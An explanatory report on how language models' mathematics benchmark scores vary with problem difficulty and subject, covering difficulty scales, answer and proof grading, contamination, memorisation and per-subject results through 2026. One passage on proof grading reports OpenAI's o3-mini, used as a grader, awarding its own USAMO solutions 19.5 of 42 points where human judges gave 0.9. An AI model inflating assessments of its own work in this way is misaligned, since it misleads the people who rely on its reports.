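# How language models' mathematical accuracy varies with difficulty and subject

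## How mathematics tests label difficulty and subject

Large language models are computer programs that learn to predict text from very large collections of writing and can answer questions put in ordinary words. Researchers measure how well these models do mathematics by giving them a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with known solutions, most often from student contests, and counting how many they get right. Models usually solve fewer problems as the problems get harder, and they do better in some branches of mathematics than in others. They are generally thought to be weakest in number theory, the study of whole numbers, and combinatorics, the study of counting, arranging and constructing finite objects.

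Comparing models' scores by difficulty and subject requires labels for how hard each problem is and which subject it belongs to, such as number theory. People, and lately models too, assign these labels, and their methods vary considerably.

### The four subjects

Olympiad problems usually fall under algebra, geometry, number theory or combinatorics. In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) gave six university students a quiz of twenty contest problems, which included a short example from each subject.

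Algebra deals with unknown quantities and the equations they satisfy. The quiz problem is to find the sum of all x such that |x − 1| = 7. The bars mean a number's size regardless of its sign, so x − 1 is either 7 or −7, x is either 8 or −6, and the sum is 2.

In the geometry problem, triangle ABC has AB = 8, BC = 15 and AC = 17, and the task is to find the distance from C to M, the midpoint of AB. Since 8² + 15² = 17², the triangle has a right angle at B. M is 4 from B, so CM² = 4² + 15² = 241, and CM is √241, about 15.5.

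Number theory covers divisibility, primes and remainders. An example problem is to find the remainder when 1 + 2 + 2² + … + 2¹⁰⁰ is divided by 7. The sum has 31 digits, but there is no need to compute it. Successive powers of 2 leave remainders of 1, 2 and 4 when divided by 7, and this pattern repeats. The three remainders add up to 7, so each block of three terms contributes nothing to the final remainder. The 101 terms make 33 complete blocks with two terms left over, whose remainders are 1 and 2, so the answer is 3.

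That calculation is an example of modular arithmetic, which uses the remainders left after division by a fixed number, the modulus. A twelve-hour clock works the same way, so five hours after nine o'clock it shows two. Replacing each number with its remainder before adding or multiplying does not change the final remainder. Another quiz question asks for the remainder when 2n + 1 is divided by 7, if n leaves a remainder of 3. Replacing n with 3 gives 2 × 3 + 1 = 7, so the remainder is 0. The answer is the same for every such n, including 3 and 7,000,003.

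In the combinatorics problem, a club of 25 members chooses a president, a secretary and a treasurer, and one person may hold two offices but not all three. Without the restriction there are 25 × 25 × 25 = 15,625 choices. In 25 of them one member holds all three offices, which leaves 15,600.

Harder combinatorics problems often ask for the largest or smallest possible value of something, such as the largest number of rooks that fit on a chessboard with none attacking another. Proving that the answer is eight takes a construction and a bound. The construction places eight rooks along the diagonal, and the bound follows because none of the eight rows can hold two rooks. A solver who finds only the construction can still give the right number.

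A problem can belong to more than one subject. AoPS Wiki's *Competition ratings*, a page that contest enthusiasts edit on the site of the training company Art of Problem Solving (AoPS), includes a counting problem that is solved using divisibility rules. The task is to find how many five-digit numbers that alternate between two different digits, like 37373, are divisible by 15. Such a number begins and ends with the same digit, which must be 5. The digits must also add up to a multiple of 3, so the other digit is 0, 3, 6 or 9, which gives four numbers.

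Benchmarks classify counting problems differently. Most benchmarks with school-level material have a category such as "counting and probability", whereas *Omni-MATH* (Gao, Song and colleagues, 2024) has "discrete mathematics". *Omni-MATH* contains 4,428 competition problems, which OpenAI's GPT-4o sorted into a tree of subjects, with up to three places for each problem. The instructions to GPT-4o also gave "Applied Mathematics", then "Probability", then "Combinations" as a sample classification, so some counting problems may well fall entirely outside discrete mathematics. Combinatorics scores from different benchmarks therefore do not necessarily cover the same kind of problem.

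### Checking answers and marking proofs

Most of the evidence comes from final-answer benchmarks, which check the answer but not the reasoning. In MATH, a benchmark created by Hendrycks and colleagues, models put the answer in a marked box so that a program could standardise its format and compare it with the stored answer. Simple matching can treat equal answers, such as 5/2 and 2.5, as different. The research organisation Epoch AI runs three checks on the hardest MATH problems: one matches text, one uses algebra software to recognise equal expressions, and one asks another language model whether the two answers agree.

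Model judges do this narrow job well, so misread answers are now a minor source of error. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), a model judge agreed with human graders on 791 of 800 answers to olympiad problems. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes the MathArena evaluation platform, which its team switched to a model judge in August 2026. They found that the judge gave the correct verdict on 99.65% of earlier responses.

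A model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, and a benchmark that grades only final answers gives it full marks. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* includes an example from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, which was asked for the smallest value of (a² + b²)/(a − b) when a and b are positive, a > b and ab = 8. GPT-2 misapplied a standard inequality, produced an expression that still contained an unknown, and declared it equal to 8, which is the correct answer.

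Proof grading means marking the whole written argument. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) graded models' solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), a contest of six proof problems. Each model tried each problem four times. Two former olympiad contestants independently marked every solution out of seven points, using a scheme drawn up beforehand. This takes skilled people a lot of time, so the researchers also tried three models as graders, giving them the marking scheme and a correct solution. OpenAI's o3-mini gave its own solutions 19.5 points out of 42, while the human judges gave them 0.9.

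Graders have improved since. Luong and colleagues, a team at Google DeepMind, found that marks from a Gemini model correlated highly with expert marks, though they relied on human experts for their main results. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, report that checking olympiad proofs still depends mainly on expert inspection. Formal proofs avoid the need for a judge because the solver writes them in a language such as Lean, so a computer can check every step. Dekoninck and colleagues include such a test on their platform, and note that formal proofs are substantially harder for models to produce than ordinary ones.

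A model's score depends partly on how its answers are marked. In tests by Luong and colleagues, GPT-5, OpenAI's main model in late 2025, answered 65.6% of 400 short-answer olympiad problems correctly but earned 20.0% of the available points on 30 advanced proof problems. The proof problems are probably also harder, so stricter marking likely explains only part of the gap.

The models in these proof tests were mostly reasoning models, which are language models trained further to write out a long chain of working before they answer. Much of that training uses reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, and in mathematics the reward has typically been for a correct final answer. Petrov and colleagues saw the effect of this training in proofs. On a USAMO problem about finding all k with a certain property, a reasoning model called QwQ correctly worked out that every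 even number has it, but then gave only 2 as its boxed answer.

### The MATH dataset

Many comparisons of difficulty and subject are based on MATH, a dataset of 12,500 problems from American school competitions such as the AMC 10, the AMC 12 and the AIME, a harder exam for students who do well on the AMC. The dataset has 7,500 problems for training and 5,000 for testing. Each problem is labeled with one of seven subjects: prealgebra, algebra, intermediate algebra, precalculus, geometry, number theory, and counting and probability.

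Each problem in the MATH dataset also has a difficulty level from 1 to 5, following AoPS. Hendrycks and colleagues assigned levels within each subject, giving level 1 to the problems easiest for humans and level 5 to the hardest. The levels therefore rank problems within a subject, but the same level can mean different difficulty in different subjects. Hendrycks and colleagues noted that prealgebra is generally easier than precalculus, so a level 5 prealgebra problem may be easier than a mid-level precalculus problem. Treating a level as a fixed amount of difficulty leads to misread comparisons between subjects, and this also affects any sample that draws equally from every level.

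On the quiz of 20 MATH problems, a student who disliked mathematics solved 8 in an hour without a calculator. A three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) solved 18 and missed the other two because of arithmetic slips. Gao and colleagues rate MATH's difficulty at about 2 on a ten-point scale that also covers harder contests. By 2024 the best models had nearly saturated MATH, which happens when they solve almost every problem and their scores no longer distinguish them.

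### Other scales of difficulty

The ten-point scale comes from the AoPS Wiki. It runs from beginners' problems at 1 to historically hard olympiad problems at 10, and mostly rates groups of problems, such as questions 11 to 13 of the AIME. The ratings reflect how hard experienced contestants think a typical problem in each group is for a student. Many ratings are not directly comparable, according to the wiki page, because contests differ in their rules and time limits.

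At the IMO, a problem's position roughly indicates its difficulty. Contestants get three problems on each of two days, normally in increasing order of difficulty, so problems 1 and 4 are usually the easiest, 2 and 5 are harder, and 3 and 6 are the hardest. Luong and colleagues based their easy, medium and hard categories on these pairs. The order reflects the jury's guess about difficulty before any contestant has seen the problems, and Chen (2024), in *MOHS was a mistake*, complains that juries get only a few days to work through more than thirty candidate problems.

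Evan Chen, a coach of the US olympiad team, rates individual olympiad problems in *Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS)* (Chen, 2025). The ratings go up in steps of 5 and in practice run from 0 to 50, where 5 is a very easy IMO problem and 50 is one that perhaps five contestants or fewer solve. They assume a well-trained student, for whom basic modular arithmetic adds no difficulty, and fiddly details raise a problem's rating. A rating can contradict the difficulty implied by a problem's position on the exam. Chen gave problem 2 of the 2021 IMO a 45 and problem 6 a 35.

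Contestants' scores do not settle such disagreements. In 2017, problem 3 averaged 0.042 points out of seven and problem 2, from the same day, averaged 2.304, yet Chen rates both 40. According to Chen, problem 2 took up everyone's time and its marking scheme was generous. Chen calls the ratings personal opinion, and the 2024 essay recommends that advanced students stop using them.

Epoch AI combined the AoPS and MOHS scales to cover the range from the AIME to the IMO. The first two columns below give its conversion, and the third gives the IMO positions that the AoPS Wiki associates with each rating.

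| Rating | Problems | Typical IMO position |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | AIME questions 1 to 3 | |
| 3 | AIME questions 4 to 6 | |
| 4 | AIME questions 7 to 10 | |
| 5 | AIME questions 11 to 13 | |
| 6 | AIME questions 14 and 15 | easier 1 and 4 |
| 7 | USAMO and IMO, MOHS 5–15 | hardest 1 and 4, easy to medium 2 and 5 |
| 8 | USAMO and IMO, MOHS 20–35 | harder 2 and 5, easiest 3 and 6 |
| 9 | USAMO and IMO, MOHS 40–50 | average 3 and 6 |

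Many contests appear on neither scale. For those, Gao and colleagues showed GPT-4o the AoPS ratings with examples, then the new problem, its solution and its source, and asked it to rate the problem from 1 to 10 in steps of 0.5. These ratings are a model's estimates of what the AoPS community would have said, and they may partly reflect a contest's reputation because GPT-4o saw the source. Models may also not be able to judge how difficult a problem is for humans. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) compared models' estimates with how students fared on exam questions and found that larger models tended to agree with one another rather than with the students' results.

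The last approach defines a hard problem as one that models get wrong, without using human judgement. In the crudest version, a benchmark builder keeps only the problems that every model in some group has failed. *RIDE* (2025) uses a more refined version, which applies item response theory to the responses of 35 models. This method, which comes from exam design, estimates the test-takers' ability and the questions' difficulty together. Both versions are partly circular, because accuracy has to fall as this kind of difficulty rises, at least for the models that defined it. The ratings also go out of date when better models arrive.

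Problems that people rate as harder are usually harder for models too, though there are many exceptions. The same researchers compared AoPS ratings with models' average accuracy and found a rank correlation of −0.52, where −1 would mean that accuracy always fell as the rating rose and 0 that the two were unrelated.

*LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) predicts difficulty from a model's internal activity. The predictions correlated at 0.88 with human ratings of AMC problems, but at only 0.58 with ratings based on models' own attempts at a set of school word problems. Because the problems differ as well as the ratings, this is only rough evidence that the two kinds of rating measure different things.

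### The claim under test

In *Token-by-Token Regeneration and Domain Biases*, Evstafev (2025) had ten mostly small models write Python programs to solve 945 problems from the MATH benchmark, 27 from each combination of subject and level. Accuracy fell by 10 to 32% between level 1 and level 5, and was highest in algebra and lowest in number theory. Summarising earlier research, he writes that models often struggle with "combinatorics and modular arithmetic".

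The general claim is that language models' accuracy falls as difficulty rises, and that number theory and combinatorics are persistently hard for them. Testing the first part requires difficulty ratings that are not based on the models' own failures. Testing the second requires number theory and combinatorics problems that are no harder, by human standards, than the algebra and geometry problems they are compared with. Ten models from a single period also cannot show that a weakness persists across generations of models, and in Evstafev's own results only number theory stands out as a weakness.

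## Benchmark scores by difficulty

Models' scores fall as problems get harder, often steeply, on all of several benchmarks with difficulty ratings based on the AoPS scale. These ratings come mostly from human judgement rather than from which problems models got wrong. Models can now solve much harder problems than in 2024, so older scores are a poor guide to current systems.

### Two benchmarks from 2024

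Gao and colleagues built Omni-MATH because older tests had become too easy. The best models of 2021 solved less than 7% of the MATH benchmark, and OpenAI's o1 solved 94.8% of it in 2024. The new problems came from contest websites, the AoPS Wiki and the AoPS forum. Because users' forum answers can be wrong, the team discarded any problem whose posted answers disagreed, and two annotators checked each of the rest. Only 888 of the 17,502 forum problems remained.

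Gao and colleagues tested 15 models and grouped the results into four tiers by difficulty rating. The table shows the percentage of correct final answers for five of the models. The two o1 models are early reasoning models, and the other three are ordinary language models, two of which had extra training in mathematics.

| Model | Ratings 1–3 | Ratings 3–5 | Ratings 5–7 | Ratings 7–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
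| InternLM2-Math | 43 | 8 | 10 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 68 | 25 | 22 | 16 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 71 | 31 | 28 | 22 |
| o1-preview | 80 | 51 | 42 | 38 |
| o1-mini | 82 | 63 | 49 | 43 |

GPT-4o's score drops by 43 points between the easiest tier and the next, and then by only 9 points over the remaining two. For o1-mini, the successive drops are 19, 14 and 6 points. Some flattening makes sense, since making problems harder barely lowers a model's score once they are already far beyond its ability.

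GPT-4o still gets 16% of the hardest problems right, which is odd given that it fails three quarters of those rated 3–5. Olympiad answers are often small whole numbers or simple formulas, so a model can sometimes guess one after trying a few small cases. Some of the problems may also have been in its training data. The ratings are rough too. Four of the five lowest-scoring models did slightly better on problems rated 5–7 than on those rated 3–5, which suggests that the ratings misorder these problems for weak models.

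*HARP* (Yue, Madaan and colleagues, 2024) collects 5,409 problems from American contests held between 1950 and 2024, including 4,780 whose answers a program can check. Each problem has a level from 1 to 6, based on the AoPS ratings of the contests. On the 197 problems at level 6, o1-mini was right 41.1% of the time and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro 9.6%. The same models scored 90.0% and 86.5% on MATH, so a good overall score on an easy test can hide a large difference on hard problems. The o1-mini figure may be too low, because Yue and colleagues limited its output to 8,192 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), and hard problems take longer to work through.

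Accuracy fell as the level rose for nearly all of the ten models, except Meta's Llama models, which improved slightly on the hardest problems. Their solutions to those problems often switched to the right answer without justification, and Yue and colleagues suspect that the problems or their solutions were in the training data, which is known as contamination. All the HARP problems are on the AoPS Wiki. Omni-MATH also draws on public websites, so contamination may account for some of the scores in its hardest tier too.

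Difficulty levels are also hard to compare across benchmarks. HARP shares 790 problems with MATH, and most of those rated level 5 in MATH are rated only level 3 or 4 in HARP.

### From contests to research questions

In 2025 Epoch AI put models' scores on its combined AoPS and MOHS scale. It used only problems from that year's AIME, USAMO and IMO, to reduce the risk of contamination.

| Rating | Problems | Best results in 2025 |
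|---|---|---|
| 2–5 | AIME questions 1 to 13 | several models above 95% |
| 6 | 4 | GPT-5 at 69% |
| 7 | 5 | some model solved each problem at least once |
| 8 | 4 | solved in companies' own runs |
| 9 | 2 | no model solved either |

The samples at the highest difficulty ratings are very small. GPT-5 tried each of the four problems rated 6 four times, so its 69% score represents 11 correct answers out of 16. Epoch AI therefore added the 15 harder problems from HMMT, a tournament organised by Harvard and MIT students, and GPT-5 scored 78% on those. Epoch AI also added a 2024 problem rated 9, which a public version of Google's Deep Think failed in all ten attempts. Even with that addition, only three problems are rated 9, and Epoch AI names sample size as the main limitation.

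Models improved quickly during 2025. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* covers 105 problems from the AIME, HMMT and a mock AIME, and at that point models had solved all but four. One of the four, the last question of a 2025 AIME paper, is rated 6, and GPT-5 later solved it at least once.

Contests up to that level are no longer useful as tests. *AIME 2026*, a test in a UK government collection, consists of that year's 30 AIME problems. Their answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so guessing would rarely succeed. By June 2026, the top score on LLM Reference's *AIME 2026* leaderboard was 99.2%, or about one wrong answer in 120. Alibaba's Qwen3.7 Max leads LLM Stats' *HMMT Feb 26* table with 97.1%.

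Dekoninck and colleagues have retired all the contest benchmarks on their MathArena platform, citing saturation and contamination. The retired tests include the 2026 USAMO, a contest whose problems usually rate between 7 and 9, and a set of the hardest final-answer problems from 2025. MathArena now takes its questions from newly published mathematics papers. These also became too easy, so in August 2026 the team started to favour questions that had been open until the paper answered them.

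On final-answer questions from October 2026 papers, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 90.4%, while two leading open models, Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1, scored 45.7% and 38.3%. Dekoninck and colleagues estimate that o4-mini, the best model of May 2025, would average 17.6% on the platform's current tests, against 80.6% for GPT-6.1 Sol. These tests have no AoPS ratings, so they can't extend Epoch AI's scale. They do show that a strong model's accuracy still depends on question difficulty, though contest problems are no longer hard enough to reveal it.

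### Errors in long solutions

Accuracy falls partly because harder problems usually need longer solutions, and every extra step is another chance to make an error. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability 0.99, and errors in different steps are independent. It then completes a 10-step solution without error with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, and a 100-step solution with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

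The same arithmetic helps explain why progress can look sudden. If a model's error rate falls from one step in 100 to one in 1,000, its success rate on 100-step solutions rises from 37% to 90%. In general, cutting the error rate to a tenth lets a model handle solutions about ten times as long with the same success rate.

Yue and colleagues found that all ten of their models, including those not trained to reason at length, wrote longer solutions to harder problems. Human solutions got longer too. *How Hard is Math?* (Helzerman, Wilson and McLeman, 2026) tested six models on 1,000 problems from HARP and 1,000 from Omni-MATH. Solution length accounted for 17.5% of the variation in HARP's difficulty levels, slightly more than the 13.5% accounted for by whether the solution was correct. On Omni-MATH, length accounted for only 6.4%. Length is therefore one part of difficulty, but probably not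 the largest.

The steps of a real solution also depend on one another. A model that chooses a hopeless approach at the start will fail however carefully it calculates. A model can also notice that a result looks wrong and go back, as reasoning models often do. In the 100-step example, a model that caught and repaired half of its errors would succeed about 61% of the time instead of 37%, and one that repaired nine in ten would succeed about 90% of the time. Checking helps less when the cause of an error also makes the model miss it. Grok 4, xAI's main model in mid-2025, caught some but not all of its own mistakes, according to Epoch AI.

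*Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers* (2025) describes a loop in which GPT-5 writes a proof, checks it in a separate stage and tries again, for up to 15 rounds. The number of rounds measures how hard the problem was for the system.

Compounding errors best explain failures on problems that a solver can finish by patient calculation. According to Epoch AI's report on Grok 4, the harder olympiad problems demand more than a long solution. The solver also has to find general facts about the objects in the problem and come up with something new. Higher accuracy per step doesn't give the solver an idea it lacks.

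### Solving a problem once or every time

A score of 50% can mean that a model solves half the problems every time, or that it solves every problem half the time. Retrying helps only in the second case. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5's results on problems rated 6 were close to the second case, because it solved each of the four problems in at least one of its four attempts.

The zeros at rating 9 rule out reliable success but not occasional success. A model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt would still fail four times in a row about 66% of the time, and ten times in a row about 35% of the time.

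Yue and colleagues measured the effect of retrying by having Gemini 1.5 Pro attempt HARP problems 64 times each. A single attempt was right 57.3% of the time, but the model found the right answer at least once for 85.7% of the problems. Some of these successes may have been lucky guesses.

A user who doesn't know the correct answer can choose the most common one among the 64 attempts. This method, called voting, works when the correct attempts agree and the wrong ones differ, and it raised accuracy to 66.3%. For about another 19% of the problems, the correct answer appeared among the attempts but was not the most common. Voting helped more as problems got harder, except at the hardest level, where the correct answer was probably too rare to be the most common.

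Another way to choose is to have a model score the attempts. Gao and colleagues tried this on Omni-MATH with 256 attempts per problem, and it made almost no difference. Qwen2.5-Math-72B's accuracy went from 36.2% to 36.0%. The MathArena team had more success with proofs. A model wrote 32 proofs and then judged them in pairs, eliminating one each time, until one was left. This method had nearly doubled performance in the team's earlier tests.

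The benefit of retrying therefore depends on how easily someone can check an answer. In the 100-step example, four independent attempts would include at least one correct solution about 84% of the time, compared with 37% for a single attempt. Retrying has its full benefit for formal proofs, because a computer can reject every failed attempt. If the model has to judge its own work, the gain depends on how well it recognises a correct solution.

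### Memorised methods

Some of the models' success on hard problems in 2024 came from methods they had learned for particular types of problem. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested this by rewriting 279 level 5 MATH problems in two ways. The simple version typically changes the numbers, so the original method still works. The hard version changes the wording as little as possible while making the original method fail. Twelve PhD students wrote the new problems and checked each other's answers. The models were not allowed to run code, because a brute-force search would have solved many of the problems.

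| Model | Original | Simple version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |

All 18 models in the study did worse on the hard versions, and o1-mini's score fell by about 16 points. Memorisation explains only part of that drop, because the hard versions also require more difficult mathematics. To estimate how much it explains, Huang and colleagues read 20 of o1-mini's wrong answers to hard versions of problems it had solved in an easier version. They attributed 40% of these errors to memorisation. The model solved an easier version but failed the hard one on about a fifth of the problems, so memorisation accounts for failures on roughly eight problems in every hundred, though 20 cases is a small sample.

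One of the original problems seats ten people around a table, chooses three at random to give a presentation, and asks for the probability that the three were in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to choose three people and 10 ways to choose three in consecutive seats, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three present in a specific order, and the second presenter must sit next to both the first and the third. For three people in consecutive seats, only a third of the orders put the middle person second, so the answer is 1/36. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes treated the new condition as the old one and answered 1/12. It solved the hard version in 10 of 20 trials.

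In another case, the original problem asked for all whole numbers n with a certain property, and the hard version asked for only the smallest. In 5 of 20 trials, o1-mini correctly found 10 and 13 but gave both as its answer instead of just 10.

Huang and colleagues also checked whether models did better on MATH's training problems than on its test problems. o1-mini scored about the same on both, but some smaller models did not. MetaMath-13B solved 32% of the original level 5 training problems and 5% of the original level 5 test problems. Training on those problems is legitimate, but the gap shows how much familiarity can raise a score at the top difficulty level.

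### Whether people and models find the same problems hard

Vatter points out in *The spiky mathematical intelligence of LLMs* that the two AI systems with gold-medal scores at the 2025 IMO solved every problem except the sixth, which nearly all the human contestants also failed to solve.

The agreement is much looser across larger sets of problems. Helzerman and colleagues combined all their data on six models' attempts, such as correctness, length and the model's confidence in each word, with the problem's length and whether it included a diagram. Together these accounted for 30% of the variation in HARP's levels and 18% in Omni-MATH's ratings. The researchers also trained a small language model to predict a problem's rating from its text and a human solution. It was right 42 to 57% of the time on its training benchmark but only 29 to 37% on the other. Difficulty apparently means somewhat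 different things in the two benchmarks, even though both follow AoPS.

The next analysis covered 360 problems, rated 7 to 9 for difficulty, from the Putnam, a very hard contest for North American undergraduates. Human scores tracked the ratings closely, with a correlation of magnitude 0.80, but the models' accuracy stayed flat. All six models were small or old, and none was a reasoning model. Most of the problems were probably far too hard for them, which would also explain why Omni-MATH scores level off in the hardest tiers. The result is weak evidence about models that can solve most Putnam problems.

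People and models also work differently. Contestants have little time and look for shortcuts, whereas the models of 2025 mostly ground through the calculation, according to Epoch AI's report on Grok 4. One AIME problem rotates the curve y = x² − 4 by 60° about the origin and asks where the original and rotated curves meet in the lower right quarter of the plane. Models worked out the equation of the rotated curve, substituted one equation into the other and solved

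3x⁴ + 2√3x³ − 25x² − 6√3x + 40 = 0.

A person may notice that the two curves are mirror images in the line y = −√3x, so the point must lie on that line. That leaves the quadratic x² + √3x − 4 = 0, which a school student could solve.

This suggests that a problem is hard for a person when the shortcut is hard to spot, and hard for a model when the calculation is long or difficult to set up. When Epoch AI wrote its report, no model had solved four of the problems, including one about cutting up a cardboard triangle and rearranging the pieces. The standard solution uses ordinary school geometry, but working out the coordinates of the rearranged pieces would take a very long calculation.

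Access to a computer also changes how hard a problem is. The AIME question that GPT-5 later solved asks how many triples of whole numbers from 1 to 729 have cubes that add up to a multiple of 2,187. That is hard by hand, but a short program can test all 387 million triples.

The best-known problem that people can solve and models could not is in group theory. A group is a collection of operations that can be combined and undone. The order in which they are combined can matter, so xy need not equal yx. In *No LLM Solved Yu Tsumura's 554th Problem*, Frieder and Hart (2025) gave models this problem, which comes from a mathematics website. It describes a group that consists of everything that can be built from x and y, where xy² = y³x and yx² = x³y. The task is to prove that the group contains only the identity, the operation that does nothing.

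The first equation can be rewritten as xy²x⁻¹ = y³, so placing x before and x⁻¹ after an even power of y multiplies the exponent by 3/2. Doing this three times to y⁸ gives y¹², then y¹⁸, then y²⁷, so x³y⁸x⁻³ = y²⁷. The second equation says that x³ = yx²y⁻¹. Substituting this into x³y⁸x⁻³ gives y(x²y⁸x⁻²)y⁻¹, which is y¹⁸. So y²⁷ = y¹⁸, and therefore y⁹ = 1. Doing the same operation twice to y⁴ gives y⁹, so y⁴ = 1 as well. Since y⁹ and y⁴ are both 1, y = 1. The second equation then becomes x² = x³, so x = 1.

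Sixteen models, including o3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Grok 4, each had one attempt in late July or early August 2025, and none solved the problem. Six made an unjustified claim and five made an algebra error. OpenAI's o3 wrongly inferred that xyx⁻¹ is a power of y because xy²x⁻¹ is. Frieder and Hart suggest that the proof needs a deep search through equations that follow from the two given ones, and that models either make a mistake before finding the useful equations or don't search far enough. A full solution had been online since 2017, and 60 visitors to the website said they had solved the problem, though the number who tried is unknown.

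*No LLM Aced Yu Tsumura's 554th Problem*, a follow-up with 31 models from 2025 and 2026, reports that none of them solves the problem consistently, whereas in 2025 none had solved it at all. According to the follow-up, the problem came from a search through more than 300 group theory problems, and few of the others made models fail consistently. Some problems are manageable for people and very hard for models, but a few such cases would barely change average scores at any difficulty level.

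## Benchmark scores by subject

The ranking of subjects by score changes from test to test, but olympiad-style combinatorics comes last or close to last on most tests. Number theory usually ranks in the middle or higher, despite its reputation as the other weak spot.

### Nine sets of results

Two papers report MATH scores by subject. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) covers GPT-2 and GPT-3. *When Correct Isn't Usable* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) covers three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts during training. Gao and colleagues (2024) report scores by subject for another benchmark, Omni-MATH.

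Sun, Min and colleagues (2025) introduced OlymMATH in *Challenging the Boundaries of Reasoning*. They collected its problems by hand from printed magazines and textbooks so that models were less likely to have seen them. It has 100 easy problems, about as hard as the AIME, and 100 much harder ones. *UGMathBench*, by Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), uses 5,062 homework problems from a Hong Kong university's online grading system. Alibaba's *SKYLENAGE Technical Report* (2025) describes two sets, one of 100 reasoning problems and one of 150 contest-style problems, which run from high school to doctoral level. For *Putnam-like dataset summary*, Bieganowski, Skiba and colleagues (2025) wrote 96 new problems in the style of the Putnam and marked six models' full solutions out of ten.

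The last two tests also mark written solutions. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), human experts graded five models' proofs of university-level problems. *MathNet* (Wen, Zainal and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test. It collected olympiad problems from the official booklets of 47 countries and tested models on 6,400 of them. GPT-5 marked each solution out of seven by comparing it with the official one, and six or seven counted as correct.

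| Test | Models | Strongest subject | Weakest subject | Number theory | Combinatorics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 2021 | 7 versions of GPT-2 and GPT-3 | varies | varies | 3rd to last of 7 | 1st to last of 7 |
| Omni-MATH, 2024 | 15, up to o1-mini | algebra or precalculus | discrete mathematics | 3rd to 5th of 7 | last of 7 |
| OlymMATH easy, 2025 | 11, up to Gemini 2.5 Pro | number theory for 10 models | combinatorics | usually 1st of 4 | last of 4 |
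| OlymMATH hard, 2025 | the same 11 | varies | combinatorics | 1st to 3rd of 4 | last of 4 |
| UGMathBench, 2025 | 23, up to o1-mini | arithmetic | abstract algebra, differential equations, financial mathematics | not singled out | among the better subjects |
| SKYLENAGE, 2025 | 15, up to GPT-5 | varies | varies | GPT-5: 81% and 40% | GPT-5: 93% and 58% |
| Putnam-like set, 2025 | 6, up to Gemini 2.5 Pro | linear algebra | analysis | about average | none included |
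| QEDBENCH, 2026 | 5, including Gemini 3.0 Pro | differential equations, probability | combinatorics, graph theory | not singled out | among the weakest |
| MathNet, 2026 | 14, up to Gemini 3.1 Pro | algebra | geometry or discrete mathematics | 2nd of 4 for 13 models | 3rd or last of 4 |
| MATH, 2026 | 3 small models | prealgebra | precalculus | 3rd to 5th of 7 | 3rd to 5th of 7 |

The combinatorics column uses the closest category in each benchmark, which is counting and probability in MATH and discrete mathematics in Omni-MATH and MathNet. Each SKYLENAGE cell gives scores for the reasoning set and the contest set, in that order.

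### The two MATH studies

In 2021, no model reached 9% in any subject on MATH. The benchmark has about 700 test problems per subject on average, so a score of 6% is uncertain by roughly one percentage point. Scores in many subjects differed by only a point or two.

All four sizes of GPT-2 scored lowest in number theory and in counting and probability, which fits the idea that number theory and combinatorics are hard. GPT-3's results don't fit this pattern. One version scored highest in counting and probability, at 4.5%, and the largest version scored lowest in geometry, at 3.1%, although geometry was the second-best subject for the largest GPT-2. Hendrycks and colleagues trained all four sizes of GPT-2 on exercises from the Khan Academy website and about five million computer-generated ones, which they couldn't do with GPT-3. The agreement among the GPT-2 models may therefore reflect those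 exercises as much as the subjects.

The small models of 2026 scored far higher, and their weakest subjects were different. They got 60.4% in prealgebra, 58.7% in algebra, 25.2% in intermediate algebra and 15.7% in precalculus. Number theory, geometry, and counting and probability fell in between.

These figures also depend on formatting. Galeone and colleagues wanted to know whether other software could use the models' output, so they counted an answer only if it was correct and in valid JSON, a strict text format that programs can read. Mathematicians usually type formulas in LaTeX, a notation full of backslashes, and a stray backslash makes JSON invalid. In two of Qwen 2.5's five runs, badly formatted answers brought the score close to zero even though the mathematics was often right.

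The formatting requirement probably lowers precalculus scores most, because many precalculus answers contain square roots, fractions or matrices. Galeone and colleagues conclude that the gaps between subjects reflect the difficulty of the problems, since all three models showed them. But all three models also had to meet the same formatting requirement, so the shared gaps could come from either difficulty or formatting.

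### Where combinatorics comes last

The evidence that models do worse in combinatorics than in other subjects is strongest in the three tests that consist mainly of olympiad problems. The table shows the percentage of problems that some of the better-known models solved. The last column is discrete mathematics for Omni-MATH and MathNet, and combinatorics for OlymMATH.

| Test | Model | Algebra | Geometry | Number theory | Combinatorics or discrete |
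|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH | GPT-4o | 36.1 | 21.6 | 25.8 | 15.7 |
| Omni-MATH | o1-mini | 67.8 | 51.5 | 61.7 | 37.7 |
| OlymMATH hard | o3-mini | 29.5 | 29.0 | 49.5 | 17.0 |
| OlymMATH hard | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.5 | 75.5 | 59.0 | 27.5 |
| MathNet | Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.2 | 44.3 | 44.6 | 36.4 |
| MathNet | GPT-5 | 80.3 | 61.1 | 73.6 | 65.3 |
| MathNet | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.7 | 74.6 | 82.2 | 75.6 |

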